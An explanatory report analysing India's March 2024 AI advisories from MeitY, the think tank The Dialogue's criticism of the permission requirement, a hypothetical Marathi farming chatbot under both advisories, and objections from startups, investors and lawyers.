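# The Dialogue's response to India's March 2024 AI advisory

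## What the two advisories of March 2024 said

On 1 March 2024 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) sent online platforms a two-page advisory on artificial intelligence. Its most disputed clause required them to get the government's explicit permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to users in India. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a revised advisory that dropped the permission requirement and kept most of the rest. The lawyer Tripathy (2024), in *Analysis*, criticised the first advisory for not making clear what information a company had to provide to get permission or what procedure it had to follow.

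An advisory is a written instruction from a ministry, not a statute or a formally notified rule. Lawyers disputed whether these two were binding, but both rely on laws that are, and their clauses are hard to understand without knowing those laws.

### The law behind the advisories

MeitY makes the Indian government's internet policy, as IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* explains. MeitY's main instrument is the Information Technology Act, 2000, which deals largely with "intermediaries". Tripathy cites section 2(w), which defines an intermediary as anyone who receives, stores or transmits electronic records on behalf of another person, or provides a service concerning those records. This includes telecom companies, web hosts, search engines, payment sites, online marketplaces and cybercafes. The 2021 rules under the Act (the IT Rules) treat social networks as a separate class. A network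 with five million registered users in India is a "significant social media intermediary" and has further duties.

Section 79 of the Act gives intermediaries safe harbour, or protection from liability for what their users post. To keep it, an intermediary must carry out the "due diligence" listed in the IT Rules. One that fails to do so loses its protection and can face prosecution under the Act, the Indian Penal Code or other laws. MeitY's *Regulating AI and Deepfakes* (2024), a written answer to the upper house of Parliament, described this mechanism a month before the first advisory. A ministry letter about due diligence can worry a company even if the letter has no legal force, because it shows how the ministry reads the conditions for safe harbour.

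Most of the argument in March 2024 was about one of those conditions, Rule 3(1)(b). Lexplosion's *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries* reproduces its wording. An intermediary must tell its users about eleven kinds of forbidden content and make "reasonable efforts" to keep them from posting any of it. The list covers material that belongs to someone else; obscene, harassing or privacy-invading material; anything harmful to children; and infringements of patents, trademarks or copyright. It also covers misinformation, impersonation, computer viruses, and threats to India's security, public order or foreign relations. Two categories concern online games and their advertising. The eleventh is a catch-all for content that violates any law in force.

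### From deepfakes to Gemini

MeitY had been using this rule against deepfakes for some months. On 7 November 2023 it told significant social media intermediaries to identify misinformation and deepfakes, and to remove them within 36 hours of a report, according to Nagaland Tribune's *Centre issues advisory to social media companies to identify misinformation and deepfakes* (2023). Sinha's *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (2024) gives a limit of 24 hours for complaints from an aggrieved person. On 17 November Prime Minister Narendra Modi warned the country about deepfakes, and the ministry held two rounds of talks with platforms and other interested parties, according to SCC Online's *Advisory against AI-Deepfakes*. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, also announced plans that month for regulations on deepfakes. JURIST's *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes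 on social media platforms* (2023) reported that no draft had appeared by late December.

On 26 December, MeitY issued another advisory, this time to intermediaries in general. Its answer to Parliament summarises the requirements. Platforms had to tell users what content was forbidden at registration and at every login, warn them of the criminal penalties, and find and remove misinformation and impersonation, including deepfakes. Platforms that failed to comply would lose safe harbour. Hindustan Times' *Under-testing AI models must get govt permission before deployment* adds that the ministry gave companies one week to comply and send a status report, and that it was unclear whether they had ever sent one.

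The premise was that deepfakes needed no new law. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister at MeitY, held that they were misinformation made with AI, and that Rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules already prohibited misinformation. The ministry was also considering an amendment to the rules that would define deepfakes, but in mid-February Chandrasekhar told the Hindustan Times not to expect it before the general election due that spring.

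The subject then shifted from users' fakes to a model's own answers. A journalist asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Modi was a fascist. According to the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen, Gemini replied that Modi had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist". Chandrasekhar said publicly that this violated the IT Rules and the criminal law. The Hindustan Times pointed out that it was not clear which of the eleven categories the reply violated. The newspaper put the same question to Krutrim, a model from the Indian company Ola. Krutrim's reply cited limited knowledge about Modi, but it gave detailed answers about Xi Jinping and Adolf Hitler. Vaishnaw said in the last week of February that racial and other biases in Gemini would "not be tolerated".

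The first advisory followed about a week after Chandrasekhar's post. ThePrint's *Govt asks AI platforms to seek approval for deploying under-trial AI* linked it to the Gemini controversy, and Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) linked it to both the controversy and the coming election. Both links are plausible, but they rest on timing and on the ministers' remarks. The advisory does not mention Gemini and cites intermediaries' neglect of their due diligence as its reason. The ministry had also already discussed algorithmic bias for a planned Digital India Act, so the Gemini controversy may have hastened the advisory more than it inspired it.

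### The advisory of 1 March, clause by clause

DataGuidance's *India* (2024) noted on 12 March that the advisory was still not on MeitY's website. An unofficial copy of the letter, MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), carries the name of Sandip Chatterjee, coordinator of the ministry's cyber law group. The letter describes itself as a continuation of the December advisory.

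Its opening clause, on unlawful content, required platforms to "ensure" that AI used on or through their systems did not permit users to post, store or share anything that Rule 3(1)(b) forbids, or to break the IT Act in some other way. The rule itself requires only reasonable efforts. Ensuring a result is a much stricter standard, and perhaps an impossible one for a generative model, since a platform can never fully control what people type into it. IPRMENTLAW, a legal blog, made that point and asked whether a user who types an unlawful prompt has thereby "uploaded" unlawful content for which the platform is to blame. The clause is also an odd fit for the Gemini affair, because it covers what users do with AI, whereas the answer about Modi came from Google's own model.

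The next clause required platforms to make sure that their systems, with or without AI, did not "permit any bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of the electoral process". This went beyond the rule the ministry invoked. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) notes that Rule 3(1)(b) does not specifically list content that is biased or discriminatory in ways that could affect an election. Tripathy doubted that anyone could comply in full. Bias can enter a system at any point from design to deployment, and some of it shows up only in use. Many Indian languages also assign a gender to nouns, so a test for gender bias designed for English will not work for them.

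The third clause required platforms both to obtain "explicit permission of the Government of India" and to label the "possible and inherent fallibility or unreliability" of the output before making "under-testing / unreliable" AI models, software or algorithms available to users on the "Indian Internet". The clause does not specify an office to apply to, documents to submit, a test to pass or a deadline for the government's reply. It adds that platforms "may" use a "consent popup" to warn users, so the pop-up was optional. JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* found the term confused, since a consent pop-up is meant to obtain agreement and this one would only give a warning.

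Another clause repeated platforms' existing duty to explain in their terms of service the consequences of dealing in unlawful content, which were removal of the material, suspension or closure of the account, and punishment under the law.

A separate paragraph covers synthetic content, meaning text, sound, images or video that software has made or altered. If an intermediary's tools allow someone to create or modify such content in a way that could serve as misinformation or a deepfake, the intermediary should label the result or embed a permanent, unique identifier in it. The mark should make it possible to tell that the content came from the intermediary's system, or to identify the user, the intermediary and the "creator or first originator" of the deepfake. That last phrase was sensitive in India because another part of the IT Rules obliges large social media companies to help the police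 trace the first originator of certain messages. The Hindustan Times explained that here it referred to the provenance of AI-made content, not to the person who first sent a widely forwarded message. The ministry "advised" labelling, a milder word than the "must" it had used in the clause requiring permission first.

MeitY ended the letter by warning that breaches of the IT Act or the IT Rules would bring "potential penal consequences to the intermediaries or platforms or its users when identified", including prosecution under the Act and other criminal statutes. The warning did not mention breaches of the advisory itself, so on a literal reading it did not cover a company that launched an untested model without permission but otherwise kept within the law. The ministry also told all intermediaries to comply immediately and to send it an "Action Taken-cum-Status Report" within 15 days, a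 deadline that SCC Online calculated as 16 March.

### What changed on 15 March

The revised advisory came out on the evening of 15 March, the day before those reports were due. The table shows the two texts side by side.

| Duty | First advisory (1 March) | Revised advisory (15 March) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep AI from enabling unlawful content | Content under Rule 3(1)(b); other breaches of the IT Act | The same, plus "other laws in force" | Widened |
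| Prevent bias, discrimination and threats to elections | Applies to all the platform's systems, including AI | The same | Kept |
| Get government permission for under-tested or unreliable AI | Explicit permission before release | No such duty | Dropped |
| Label such AI as fallible | "Must" | "Should" | Softened |
| Warn users through a consent pop-up | Optional | Optional; an equivalent mechanism will also do | Softened |
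| Tell users the consequences of unlawful content | Through terms of service and user agreements | The same | Kept |
| Label synthetic content or embed an identifier | Mark points to the tool, the user, and the creator or first originator | Mark points to the tool, and to any user or computer that later alters the content | Widened |
| Obey the IT Act and IT Rules or face penalties | Breaches "would" bring potential penal consequences | Breaches "could" bring consequences, including prosecution | Softened |
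| Send a status report | Within 15 days | No such duty | Dropped |
| Comply immediately | Yes | Yes | Kept |

The extension to "other laws in force" adds little, at least for content, though it looks large and AZB & Partners called the resulting guidance "expansive to say the least". Rule 3(1)(b) already ends with a catch-all for any law in force, so the first advisory had incorporated the rest of Indian law by reference.

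The second advisory changed the labelling clause's scope along with its verb. A report on Nordot quotes the new wording, which covers "foundational" models and "further development on such models" as well as the models themselves. The clause now more clearly covers a company that builds a product on somebody else's unreliable model. It also replaces the undefined phrase "Indian Internet" with "users in India".

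The wider metadata duty is the only real addition. If a user changes a piece of synthetic content, its metadata should now "enable identification of such user or computer resource that has effected such change", as quoted in MyInd's *Indian government withdraws advisory mandating approval for new AI products* (2024). The first advisory already covered people who used an intermediary's tool to modify content, but the record should now stay with the file and identify anyone who alters it later. MyInd also reports that the words "first originator" were removed. The summaries by Lexplosion and JSA keep the first originator in the revised duty, but MyInd's account fits better with the sentence it quotes, which is about alteration.

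It is hard to see how an intermediary would label AI-generated content reliably. AZB & Partners note that watermarks are easy to remove, that the technology is especially immature for audio and video, and that MeitY gave no guidance on which forms of label it would accept. A platform that only hosts content has no control over it when someone else's model generates it. Tripathy expected tagging to be slow and expensive, and recalled that WhatsApp and others had technical trouble with earlier demands to identify the origin of messages.

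The texts of the two advisories do not support the claim that the ministry increased the penalties when it dropped the permission requirement. The first advisory had already threatened intermediaries, platforms and users with prosecution under the IT Act and other criminal statutes. The revised sentence, as Nordot quotes it, covers the same groups and laws, but it is if anything milder, because it replaces "would" with "could" and omits the word "penal". Some commentators read the change differently. IAPP wrote that the second advisory "did, however, expand the consequences for noncompliance", exposing all three groups to prosecution under those laws. datenschutz notizen also listed liability for all three among the differences, and JSA counted the reminder about criminal law as a change.

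### Undefined terms and the eight recipients

Neither advisory defines "under-tested" or "unreliable". Sinha noted that no Indian law defines these words and that they have no settled meaning in the scientific literature either. Tripathy observed that India also had no testing standard, certification scheme or recognised laboratory that a company could use to show its model had passed. IPRMENTLAW argued that no provider can guarantee that its model gets facts right, so the clause seems to cover every model. On that reading, the original advisory would have required government permission for all models, while the revised one required only a disclaimer, a far smaller burden that ChatGPT arguably already met with the notice under its text box.

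Neither advisory defines "bias", "discrimination", "deepfake" or "integrity of the electoral process". IPRMENTLAW wondered whether a true statement about a politician could violate the last of these. The advisories also leave "platform" undefined, as do the IT Act and the IT Rules. Tripathy read it as a loose name for the remaining types of intermediary, such as search engines and online marketplaces, and thought that a wider reading would exceed the ministry's powers.

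As written, both advisories apply to all intermediaries and platforms. JSA described the revised one as extending to everybody duties that had applied only to "significant/large" platforms, but the first advisory contained no such limit. Chandrasekhar introduced it later, in posts exempting startups. According to MyInd, the revised advisory went to only eight services, the same ones that had received the first advisory and the December advisory on deepfakes: Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google and YouTube (for Gemini), Microsoft and LinkedIn (for OpenAI), Twitter, Snapchat and ShareChat. Inc42's *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout* reports that Adobe and two Indian model developers, Sarvam AI and Ola's Krutrim, did not receive the revised version.

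The list matches the advisory's legal basis better than its subject, AI, because it consists mostly of social media companies, over which the IT Rules give MeitY clear authority. OpenAI appears only by way of Microsoft. MyInd stressed that AI models are not themselves intermediaries under Indian law. Tripathy thought that a service such as ChatGPT could be one, and expected the advisory to affect developers outside the definition anyway, because platforms using their models would demand audits, warranties and indemnities in their contracts.

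## How The Dialogue responded

The Dialogue's known public response to the first advisory consists of two remarks by one of its managers, Jameela Sahiba, in a newspaper article of 9 March 2024. She objected that the process and timelines for getting permission were unclear, and warned that unclear instructions could hold back AI in India.

The Dialogue is a technology policy think tank in New Delhi. ITIF's *Kazim Rizvi* names Rizvi as its founding director. SCC Online's *The Dialogue*, which introduces a column by the think tank's staff, lists privacy, encryption, online safety and intermediary liability among its subjects. Jameela Sahiba, a lawyer, led its AI work and its outreach to Parliament and government. The CapTable's *Jameela Sahiba* adds that she had been chief of staff to Amar Patnaik, a member of the upper house.

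None of these profiles names The Dialogue's funders, but some of its partners are public. In 2023 it ran a programme with Open Loop, a policy project at Meta, and in 2024 Google and Microsoft joined a coalition it hosts. All three companies own services that received the advisory, so the think tank worked with companies that had a stake in the outcome. This does not show that any of them paid for The Dialogue's work or shaped Sahiba's comment.

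### Sahiba's comment

Mishra (2024) reported in *Experts call govt's advisory on AI ambiguous, suggest changes*, an article in the Indian business daily Business Standard, that experts remained dissatisfied even after the government said the advisory applied only to large firms and not to startups. Communications Today reposted the article as *Govt's AI advisory sparks expert discontent, urges clarity*, which includes Sahiba's full remarks.

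She first said that the advisory had introduced a "permission prior to deployment" process for under-tested and unreliable AI but did not explain how to seek permission or give "the timelines involved". The text of the advisory does omit both details.

She also predicted that "this fragmented regulatory effort" might make India less hospitable to innovation, because companies "may struggle to comply with unclear directives", and that the growth and sustainability of the country's AI sector would suffer. This is plausible, but she gave no example of a company that had delayed or cancelled a product. The article cites a forecast by the industry body Nasscom and the consultancy BCG that India's AI market would reach $17 billion by 2027, which shows how much was at stake but does not estimate the advisory's effect. The permission requirement lasted only two weeks, so there was little time for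 evidence to emerge either way.

Sahiba did not explain "fragmented" in the quoted remarks. She may have meant that MeitY was making AI policy through separate letters in November, December and March instead of through one law or set of rules.

Her criticism was also narrow. She did not ask the ministry to drop the permission requirement, and she did not question its legal basis or discuss the clauses on labelling and bias. The ministry could have answered her first remark by publishing an application form, an address and a time limit. The calls in the same article for public consultation and "risk-based safeguards" came from Sidharth Deb of TQH Consulting, a policy consultancy.

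On 15 March the ministry removed the process altogether. The Dialogue appears to have made no public comment on the revised advisory in the weeks that followed, so it is unclear whether the change satisfied it.

### A farming chatbot under the two advisories

A hypothetical case shows why the missing procedure mattered. In March 2024, a ten-person firm in Pune takes an open model, which anybody may download and modify, and trains it further on crop manuals. The resulting chatbot answers farmers' questions in Marathi about pests, fertiliser and sowing dates. The firm wants to launch it before the main sowing season begins in June.

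It would first have to work out whether the first advisory applied to it. An AI developer may not count as an intermediary or a platform at all, and the exemption for startups appeared only in the minister's posts on X. Hasgeek's *AI ecosystem feedback on MeitY's Advisory*, a summary of developers' concerns, found it unclear whether those posts were legally binding. A cautious firm might therefore decide to apply for permission, and it would need to know several things:

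- Which office to write to. The clause requires the permission of the "Government of India". MeitY sent the letter, so MeitY is the natural guess, but the agriculture ministry might also expect a say in advice to farmers.
- What evidence to send. The original developer may have tested the model thoroughly in English, which says little about how the adapted version handles pesticide doses in Marathi. The firm could test that itself, but it would not know how many questions to use or what error rate the government would accept.
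- How long to wait. If no reply came by June, the firm would not know whether silence meant yes or no. It would also not know whether it needed fresh permission each time it updated the model.
- How to appeal. The advisory provides no review of a refusal. The firm could try the courts, but that costs money and could easily take longer than one sowing season.

Sahiba's remark about process and timelines covers which office handled applications, what evidence it needed and how long a decision would take. She did not mention appeals or the doubts about who had to apply. The example also depends on whether the firm could rely on the minister's posts. If so, it needed no permission and could ignore all four questions. Otherwise, it was probably worse off than Google or Microsoft, whose lawyers and policy staff can call the ministry and ask.

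The revised advisory makes the four questions irrelevant, but the firm would still have to decide whether its chatbot is "unreliable". The new labelling clause applies even if the firm adapts somebody else's model. *Centre scraps requirement to seek its nod before launching untested AI* quotes the clause as calling for "appropriately labelling" the possible unreliability of the output, but the clause does not explain what is appropriate. The firm might put one notice on the opening screen or attach a warning to every answer. Many farmers may prefer to speak to the chatbot by phone, where the warning would have to be spoken instead of shown in a pop-up.

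The advisory still has a clause on bias, and the chatbot may well give better advice on cotton than on millet, or to farmers with irrigation than to those without. The advisory gives no way to tell whether that is discrimination or just a weak product. It also leaves unclear whether a warning would protect the firm if a farmer used a wrong dose the chatbot had recommended and lost a crop.

Still, the firm can now launch. If it is unsure whether the labelling clause applies, it can add a label anyway, at almost no cost. Under the first advisory, a cautious firm might have kept its product off the market for an unknown time. Sahiba's worry about unclear directives therefore still applies to the revised text, but with much less force.

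### The 2023 paper on responsible AI

The Dialogue had already published a much fuller account of how it thought India should govern AI. In *Principles for Enabling Responsible AI Innovations in India* (2023), Shekar, Sahiba and colleagues argued that most frameworks put too much of the burden on developers. They compared AI to a cylinder of cooking gas, which is dangerous if people mishandle it at home, however safe the manufacturer makes it.

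The Dialogue's scheme first divides responsibility among three groups. Developers design and build the system. Deployers, such as hospitals, schools, banks, employers and the police, obtain it and use its output to make decisions or provide services. The "impact population" is the people who use the system or are affected by its results. A company that both builds and deploys a system takes on both sets of duties.

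The paper then splits the life of an AI system into seven stages, adapted from work by the OECD and the US standards agency NIST. Five belong to developers, one to deployers and one to the impact population. It examines each stage for causes of five problems: exclusion, false predictions, copyright infringement, privacy infringement and "information disorder", which includes misinformation. The table gives one example for each stage.

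| Stage | Group | Example of what can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and design | Developers | The designers' own prejudices shape the product |
| Collect and process data | Developers | The data leave out a group or reflect past discrimination |
| Build and use the model | Developers | A model that predicts who will drop out of school uses race as a predictor |
| Verify and validate | Developers | No person checks the output, so earlier mistakes survive |
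| Deploy and operationalise | Developers | The pilot tests the system against unrepresentative data |
| Actual operationalisation | Deployers | Courts use a tool for predicting reoffending to decide the length of sentences |
| Direct usage | Impact population | People share a system's false output without knowing it is false |

The paper also separates "impact" from "harm". An impact is a measurable property of the system's behaviour, such as its rate of wrong predictions. Harm is what happens to people when somebody acts on the output. A biased school model's skewed scores are an impact, and harm follows when a school uses those scores to decide who may study mathematics. Developers can reduce impact by improving the model, and deployers can prevent much of the harm by checking the model's output and giving people a way to complain. With generative AI, ordinary users can also cause harm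 by passing on false output or feeding a system misleading material.

Shekar and colleagues then assign principles to each group and stage, drawing on Indian, OECD, G20, European and American documents, and turn them into tasks. At the design stage, for example, developers should consult the people the system will affect and decide in advance what error rate is acceptable. They should also score the idea on a "fairness index", which covers its relevance to those people, how well it serves different groups among them, whether it can work under unequal conditions, and the risk of discrimination. The same principle can require different things of different groups. Accountability, for instance, may mean board-level supervision for a developer and openness towards the people affected for a deployer. In a final chapter, they recommend that the government coordinate regulators at home, cooperate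 with other countries and work with the private sector.

In the farming example, the Pune firm is both developer and deployer. It would consult farmers before building the chatbot, set a maximum error rate for pesticide doses, test against it, and keep a person available to handle complaints. Farmers would also have a role, such as not forwarding doubtful advice to their neighbours. The first advisory put its duties on intermediaries and platforms and concentrated control just before release. In the paper's scheme, much of the work comes before or after that point, and the developer sets its own threshold for acceptable performance.

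Sahiba's comment fits this approach, since she co-wrote a paper that tried to set out what each party should do and at what stage. But the paper also leaves some uncertainty. It describes its strategies as indicative, notes that each principle would need a separate study, and gives no figure for how accurate a firm's chatbot must be.

Relying on companies to apply principles themselves is also a problem. The paper cites an IBM survey in which about 80% of chief executives were willing to build AI ethics into their business, but fewer than a quarter of their organisations had put the principles into practice. Shekar and colleagues took this as a reason to give companies more practical guidance, though a regulator could equally use it to justify binding rules.

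The Dialogue tried to provide such guidance through its programme with Open Loop. The UN's Internet Governance Forum hosted a session on the programme in 2023. The partners gave draft instructions on consulting affected communities to more than ten Indian companies in agriculture, health, finance and education. They then used the companies' experience to judge whether the instructions were clear, effective and practical. A similar trial of the permission requirement would probably have revealed the missing address and deadline within a day.

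### Rizvi's article and the CoRE-AI coalition

In July 2024, four months after the advisories, The Dialogue launched the Coalition for Responsible Evolution of AI (CoRE-AI) and became its secretariat. More than 30 organisations joined at the start. According to BOOM's *India's CoRE-AI Coalition Unites Tech Giants And Academics To Promote Responsible AI*, they included Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business AWS, Infosys, two universities and several startups. The article also says that one of the coalition's aims is to tell the government what industry, academia and startups think about AI regulation. The software company SAS (2024) announced in September that it had joined. Its head of data ethics was one of the reviewers of the 2023 paper.

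Dixit (2024), in *CoRE-AI*, describes four working groups, on innovation, data protection and privacy, human-centred AI, and AI governance. S. Krishnan, MeitY's most senior civil servant, welcomed "support, and interventions from a wide range of players" in a video message to the launch. The ministry that Sahiba had criticised in March was therefore on good terms with her organisation by July, and may always have been.

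Rizvi made the case for the coalition in a 2024 article for Storyboard18, an Indian news site. He argued that when developers, officials, academics and civil society work separately, they produce disjointed policy, inconsistent standards and gaps in regulation. CoRE-AI was meant to bring these groups together and build shared knowledge about developing and using AI responsibly. Sahiba's complaint about a "fragmented regulatory effort" was similar, but she was criticising the government's instructions, while Rizvi was describing a failure to cooperate on all sides.

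Neither Rizvi's article nor Dixit's report describes the coalition as a reaction to the advisory, and The Dialogue had been arguing for this kind of cooperation since at least 2023. The advisory may have made companies keener to join, but there is no direct evidence of that.

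## Objections from startups, investors and lawyers, and the government's replies

Sahiba's comment of 9 March came late in the dispute. MeitY issued the first advisory on the evening of Friday 1 March, and by Monday founders, investors and lawyers had objected so loudly that two ministers each announced exemptions. The exemptions addressed some of the complaints but led to new ones.

### Two weeks of argument

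The advisory surprised the industry partly because the government had seemed to rule out such a measure. In April 2023, the government told Parliament that it was not considering a law to regulate the growth of AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

On Saturday 2 March Chandrasekhar defended the change. ThePrint quotes him saying that a company could not escape prosecution by calling its platform "under trial and unreliable". He also called the advisory a signal "that this is the future of regulation", according to Kowatek's *India reverses AI stance, requires government approval for model launches*, a repost of a TechCrunch report. Critics attacked the advisory on X over the weekend. Deccan Herald (2024) reported that one user called it India's "AI Salt Tax", after the colonial tax that Gandhi defied in 1930.

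On Monday 4 March Chandrasekhar posted that only large platforms, not startups, needed permission. Later that day Vaishnaw told a press conference that the advisory did not apply to platforms in healthcare or agriculture, according to Inc42's *Amid Outcry From Startups, Centre Exempts Healthcare, Agri Platforms*. He added that it was advice to "test your model before launching", not a "regulatory framework" (The Wire, 2024).

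Longer critiques followed. Sinha's and a column by Bal, the director of the Esya Centre, another technology policy think tank, both came out on 6 March. The column's title described AI governance as "a delicate dance between innovation & oversight". The Global Trade Research Initiative (GTRI), a research group, published its proposals on 7 March. On 12 March the law firm Khaitan & Co, in *MeitY Advisory Kickstarts a New Regime for AI in India*, was still waiting for a formal clarification of who had to comply. The revised advisory came out three days later.

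### Cost and delay

Pratik Desai, whose startup Kissan AI makes tools for farmers, had been training a cheap model to recognise crop pests and diseases. He had worked full-time for four years on bringing AI to Indian farming, and called the advisory "terrible and demotivating", according to Kowatek. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India". Martin Casado, a partner at the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called it a "travesty", "anti innovation" and "anti public", according to CoinGeek.

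These posts are good evidence of the mood in the industry, but they contain little argument. Bindu Reddy, chief executive of the American company Abacus AI, was more specific. In posts quoted by The Wire, Reddy predicted forms in triplicate and "a dozen hoops to jump through", even for a company that only wanted to deploy a small open-source model, and argued that this would help the monopolies that already dominated India's economy. The developers and founders whose views Hasgeek collected also feared a "possible Big Tech monopoly". The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because an application takes roughly the same work whatever the size of the applicant, so it burdens the smallest most. But Reddy overstated the rule by claiming that every company deploying a generative model now needed approval. The clause covered only under-tested or unreliable models, although neither term was defined,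 so a nervous company might have reached the same conclusion.

Founders gave an example of such costs at a meeting of 20 founders, investors, lawyers and policy advisers in Bengaluru on 5 March. According to the organisers' summary on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal articles, they complained that India's data protection law requires even companies that are unlikely to harm anyone to pay for a data protection officer. They wanted AI rules to be stricter where the risk was higher. The investors there were less hostile to regulation than Casado, and said that a basic level of legal certainty made them more willing to invest.

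Chandrasekhar's exemption for startups directly addressed the worry about monopoly. If only large platforms had to apply, the paperwork would burden incumbents rather than their challengers. Desai called the exemption "a good start" and asked the government to define a startup by revenue and number of users. Vaishnaw's exemption for agriculture gave Desai's company a second ground for exemption. Neither exemption could satisfy Casado, who objected to requiring government approval for models at all.

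Chandrasekhar replied to that objection by arguing that cars and microprocessors go through rigorous work before they reach the market, so there should be guardrails between an AI lab and the public too. The comparison is a better argument for testing than for requiring permission. Carmakers do need to satisfy regulators, but they work to published safety standards, and the advisory had none. Chipmakers test their products exhaustively without asking a government for permission to sell them. Another article on Mondaq mentions a proposal that developers demonstrate or stress-test their product after applying, but the advisory contains no such step.

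### Who had to apply

The first advisory addressed all intermediaries and platforms. Chandrasekhar's post narrowed this to "significant platforms", a phrase that Indian law does not define. Sinha assumed that he meant significant social media intermediaries, the IT Rules' class of large social networks, but could not tell whether all other intermediaries were now exempt. The post also said the advisory was aimed at "untested" platforms. The law firm BTG Advaya pointed out in *India's IT Ministry Issues 'Advisory' On AI Products* (2024) that this word was also undefined.

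GTRI thought companies could exploit the gap. It argued that AI is so new that almost any firm in the field could call itself a startup, and that a large platform could "hive off its AI venture as a fresh start up". Even an independent startup may have a large platform among its investors, as OpenAI does with Microsoft. Sidharth Deb of TQH Consulting said in the article that Communications Today reposted that the government had not explained what counted as a startup. Participants at the Bengaluru meeting were puzzled by unicorns, startups worth more than a billion dollars, because they could be both startups and large platforms.

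The ministers also described the advisory's scope differently, with Chandrasekhar limiting it by size and Vaishnaw by sector. A national hospital chain's chatbot would need permission under Chandrasekhar's test if the chain counted as a large platform, but not under Vaishnaw's. A new social network with a thousand users would be exempt as a startup under Chandrasekhar's test but covered under Vaishnaw's, which included social media platforms. Vaishnaw gave safety as a reason for the advisory, so it is strange that he left out healthcare, where a wrong answer about a drug can injure someone.

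GTRI's own proposals, listed in Business Standard's *Govt's AI advisory needs changes, should focus on risky apps*, had a similar problem. GTRI wanted the advisory to concentrate on applications likely to spread misinformation or cause harm, but it also wanted to exempt broad fields such as medical research, education and disaster management, even though false information during a flood is surely among the more dangerous kinds. Its other suggestions were more practical. It proposed a faster approval process with deadlines for the government's answer, a phased start, and self-assessment by companies, which would report to the government only if they found significant risks. Deadlines would have addressed part of Sahiba's complaint about process and timelines.

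### Whether a post on X could narrow the advisory

A company that wanted to rely on the startup exemption had only a minister's statement to support it. IAPP noted that differences between the official text and the minister's later comments raised further doubts about whom the advisory covered. Lawyers at the Bengaluru meeting thought such statements do little to reassure people when the original wording is ambiguous.

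The effect of the minister's post on X depends on whether the advisory was binding. If it was, the post was a poor way to amend it, because the ministry had left the text unchanged and a court would start from the text. If the advisory was only advice, so was the post, which came from a minister in the same ministry. In it, he told startups that MeitY did not intend to pursue them, which was probably true and useful to know.

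Chandrasekhar's post could not protect startups from a police officer or an aggrieved user, who would look to the IT Act and the criminal law, which a minister's post cannot change. Startups also could not count on the assurance to last, because Chandrasekhar was a candidate in the coming general election and a successor could have read the advisory as written.

MeitY could easily have settled whether the advisory covered startups when it revised the text on 15 March, but it did not. The revised advisory still addresses all intermediaries and platforms, although the summary of the Bengaluru meeting describes the revision as exempting startups. Startups benefited because MeitY dropped the permission requirement for everyone.

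### Permission as an "insurance policy"

Chandrasekhar also argued that seeking permission would benefit companies. On 4 March he wrote that asking for permission, labelling the model and getting users' consent were together an "insurance policy to platforms who can otherwise be sued by consumers". In a second post that day, he extended the argument to criminal liability and the loss of safe harbour. According to Sinha, he presented prior permission as a way for companies to protect themselves if an under-tested model caused harm or enabled unlawful content.

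The lawyer Mishi Choudhary replied on X that the government has no part in a lawsuit between private parties, and asked how it could insure anyone against such a lawsuit. Sinha asked which law allowed the ministry to protect a platform that had broken the law. Sinha added that if permission was such a benefit, it was odd to deny it to startups, which can least afford to be sued.

Both objections are strong. The advisory does not give immunity to a company that obtains permission, and safe harbour depends on section 79 of the IT Act, which a ministry cannot amend by issuing an advisory. If a farmer lost a crop because a chatbot recommended the wrong dose of pesticide, the lawsuit would be about that answer and the resulting loss. The government would have approved the model months earlier, without seeing the answer.

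A weaker version of the claim may be right. A company accused of carelessness could show the court that it had tested its model, submitted it for review and warned its users. This might help its defence, but mostly because of the testing and the warning, which don't require government permission. The revised advisory kept the provision on warning users.

The argument also seems to conflict with Chandrasekhar's insistence two days earlier that being under trial did not excuse a platform. He may have meant that a company must admit its model's weaknesses before release and cannot use them as an excuse afterwards. The two statements would then be consistent, but neither justifies requiring government approval for the release.

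### Legal force and secrecy

On 4 March the lawyer Apar Gupta asked on X, "Can the minister please clarify under which legal powers or statute" the advisory was issued. The advisory cited the IT Act and the IT Rules but, as Sinha pointed out, no provision that let the ministry demand approval in advance. An advisory can explain existing duties, but the duty to get approval was new.

In *MeitY’s advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), the law firm JSA considered whether Rule 13 of the IT Rules gave the ministry the power to issue the advisory. The rule lets the ministry issue guidance to publishers, but JSA doubted that this extended to AI governance. Another difficulty was that MeitY had addressed the advisory to intermediaries, which carry other people's content, rather than to publishers, which put out their own content and are liable for it.

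Chatbots do not fit easily into either class. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, argued in Scroll's *What do a minister’s threats against Google’s chatbot mean for AI* that Rule 3(1)(b) deals with third-party information. A chatbot learns from other people's opinions but composes its own answer, so in his view the answer cannot break that rule. Nikhil Pahwa, founder of the technology news outlet Medianama, added that a conversation with a chatbot is private until somebody posts a screenshot. Narendran's argument about the rule is persuasive, but it could also hurt AI companies, because if a chatbot's answers are not third-party information, its maker may have no safe harbour for them. Narendran wanted the law to give AI some protection of its own, subject to safeguards such as filters.

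Two advocates, Ravi Singh Chhikara and Vaishali Chauhan, thought the advisory might exceed the powers in the IT Act. In The Quint's *Is the Govt's AI Advisory an Attempt To Manipulate Information*, they worried more that a government deciding which models could launch, by criteria it had not published, could favour models that gave flattering answers about it, with an election weeks away. They had no example of this, and the permission requirement did not last long enough to produce one. But the fear was reasonable, because the advisory followed a minister's anger at an answer about the prime minister. Their suggestion that the government could dictate the wording of warning labels was less convincing, since the advisory left that to the companies. Gupta had raised a related concern after the Gemini row, when he asked whether a transparent and autonomous body outside the ministry should exercise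 such powers over online speech.

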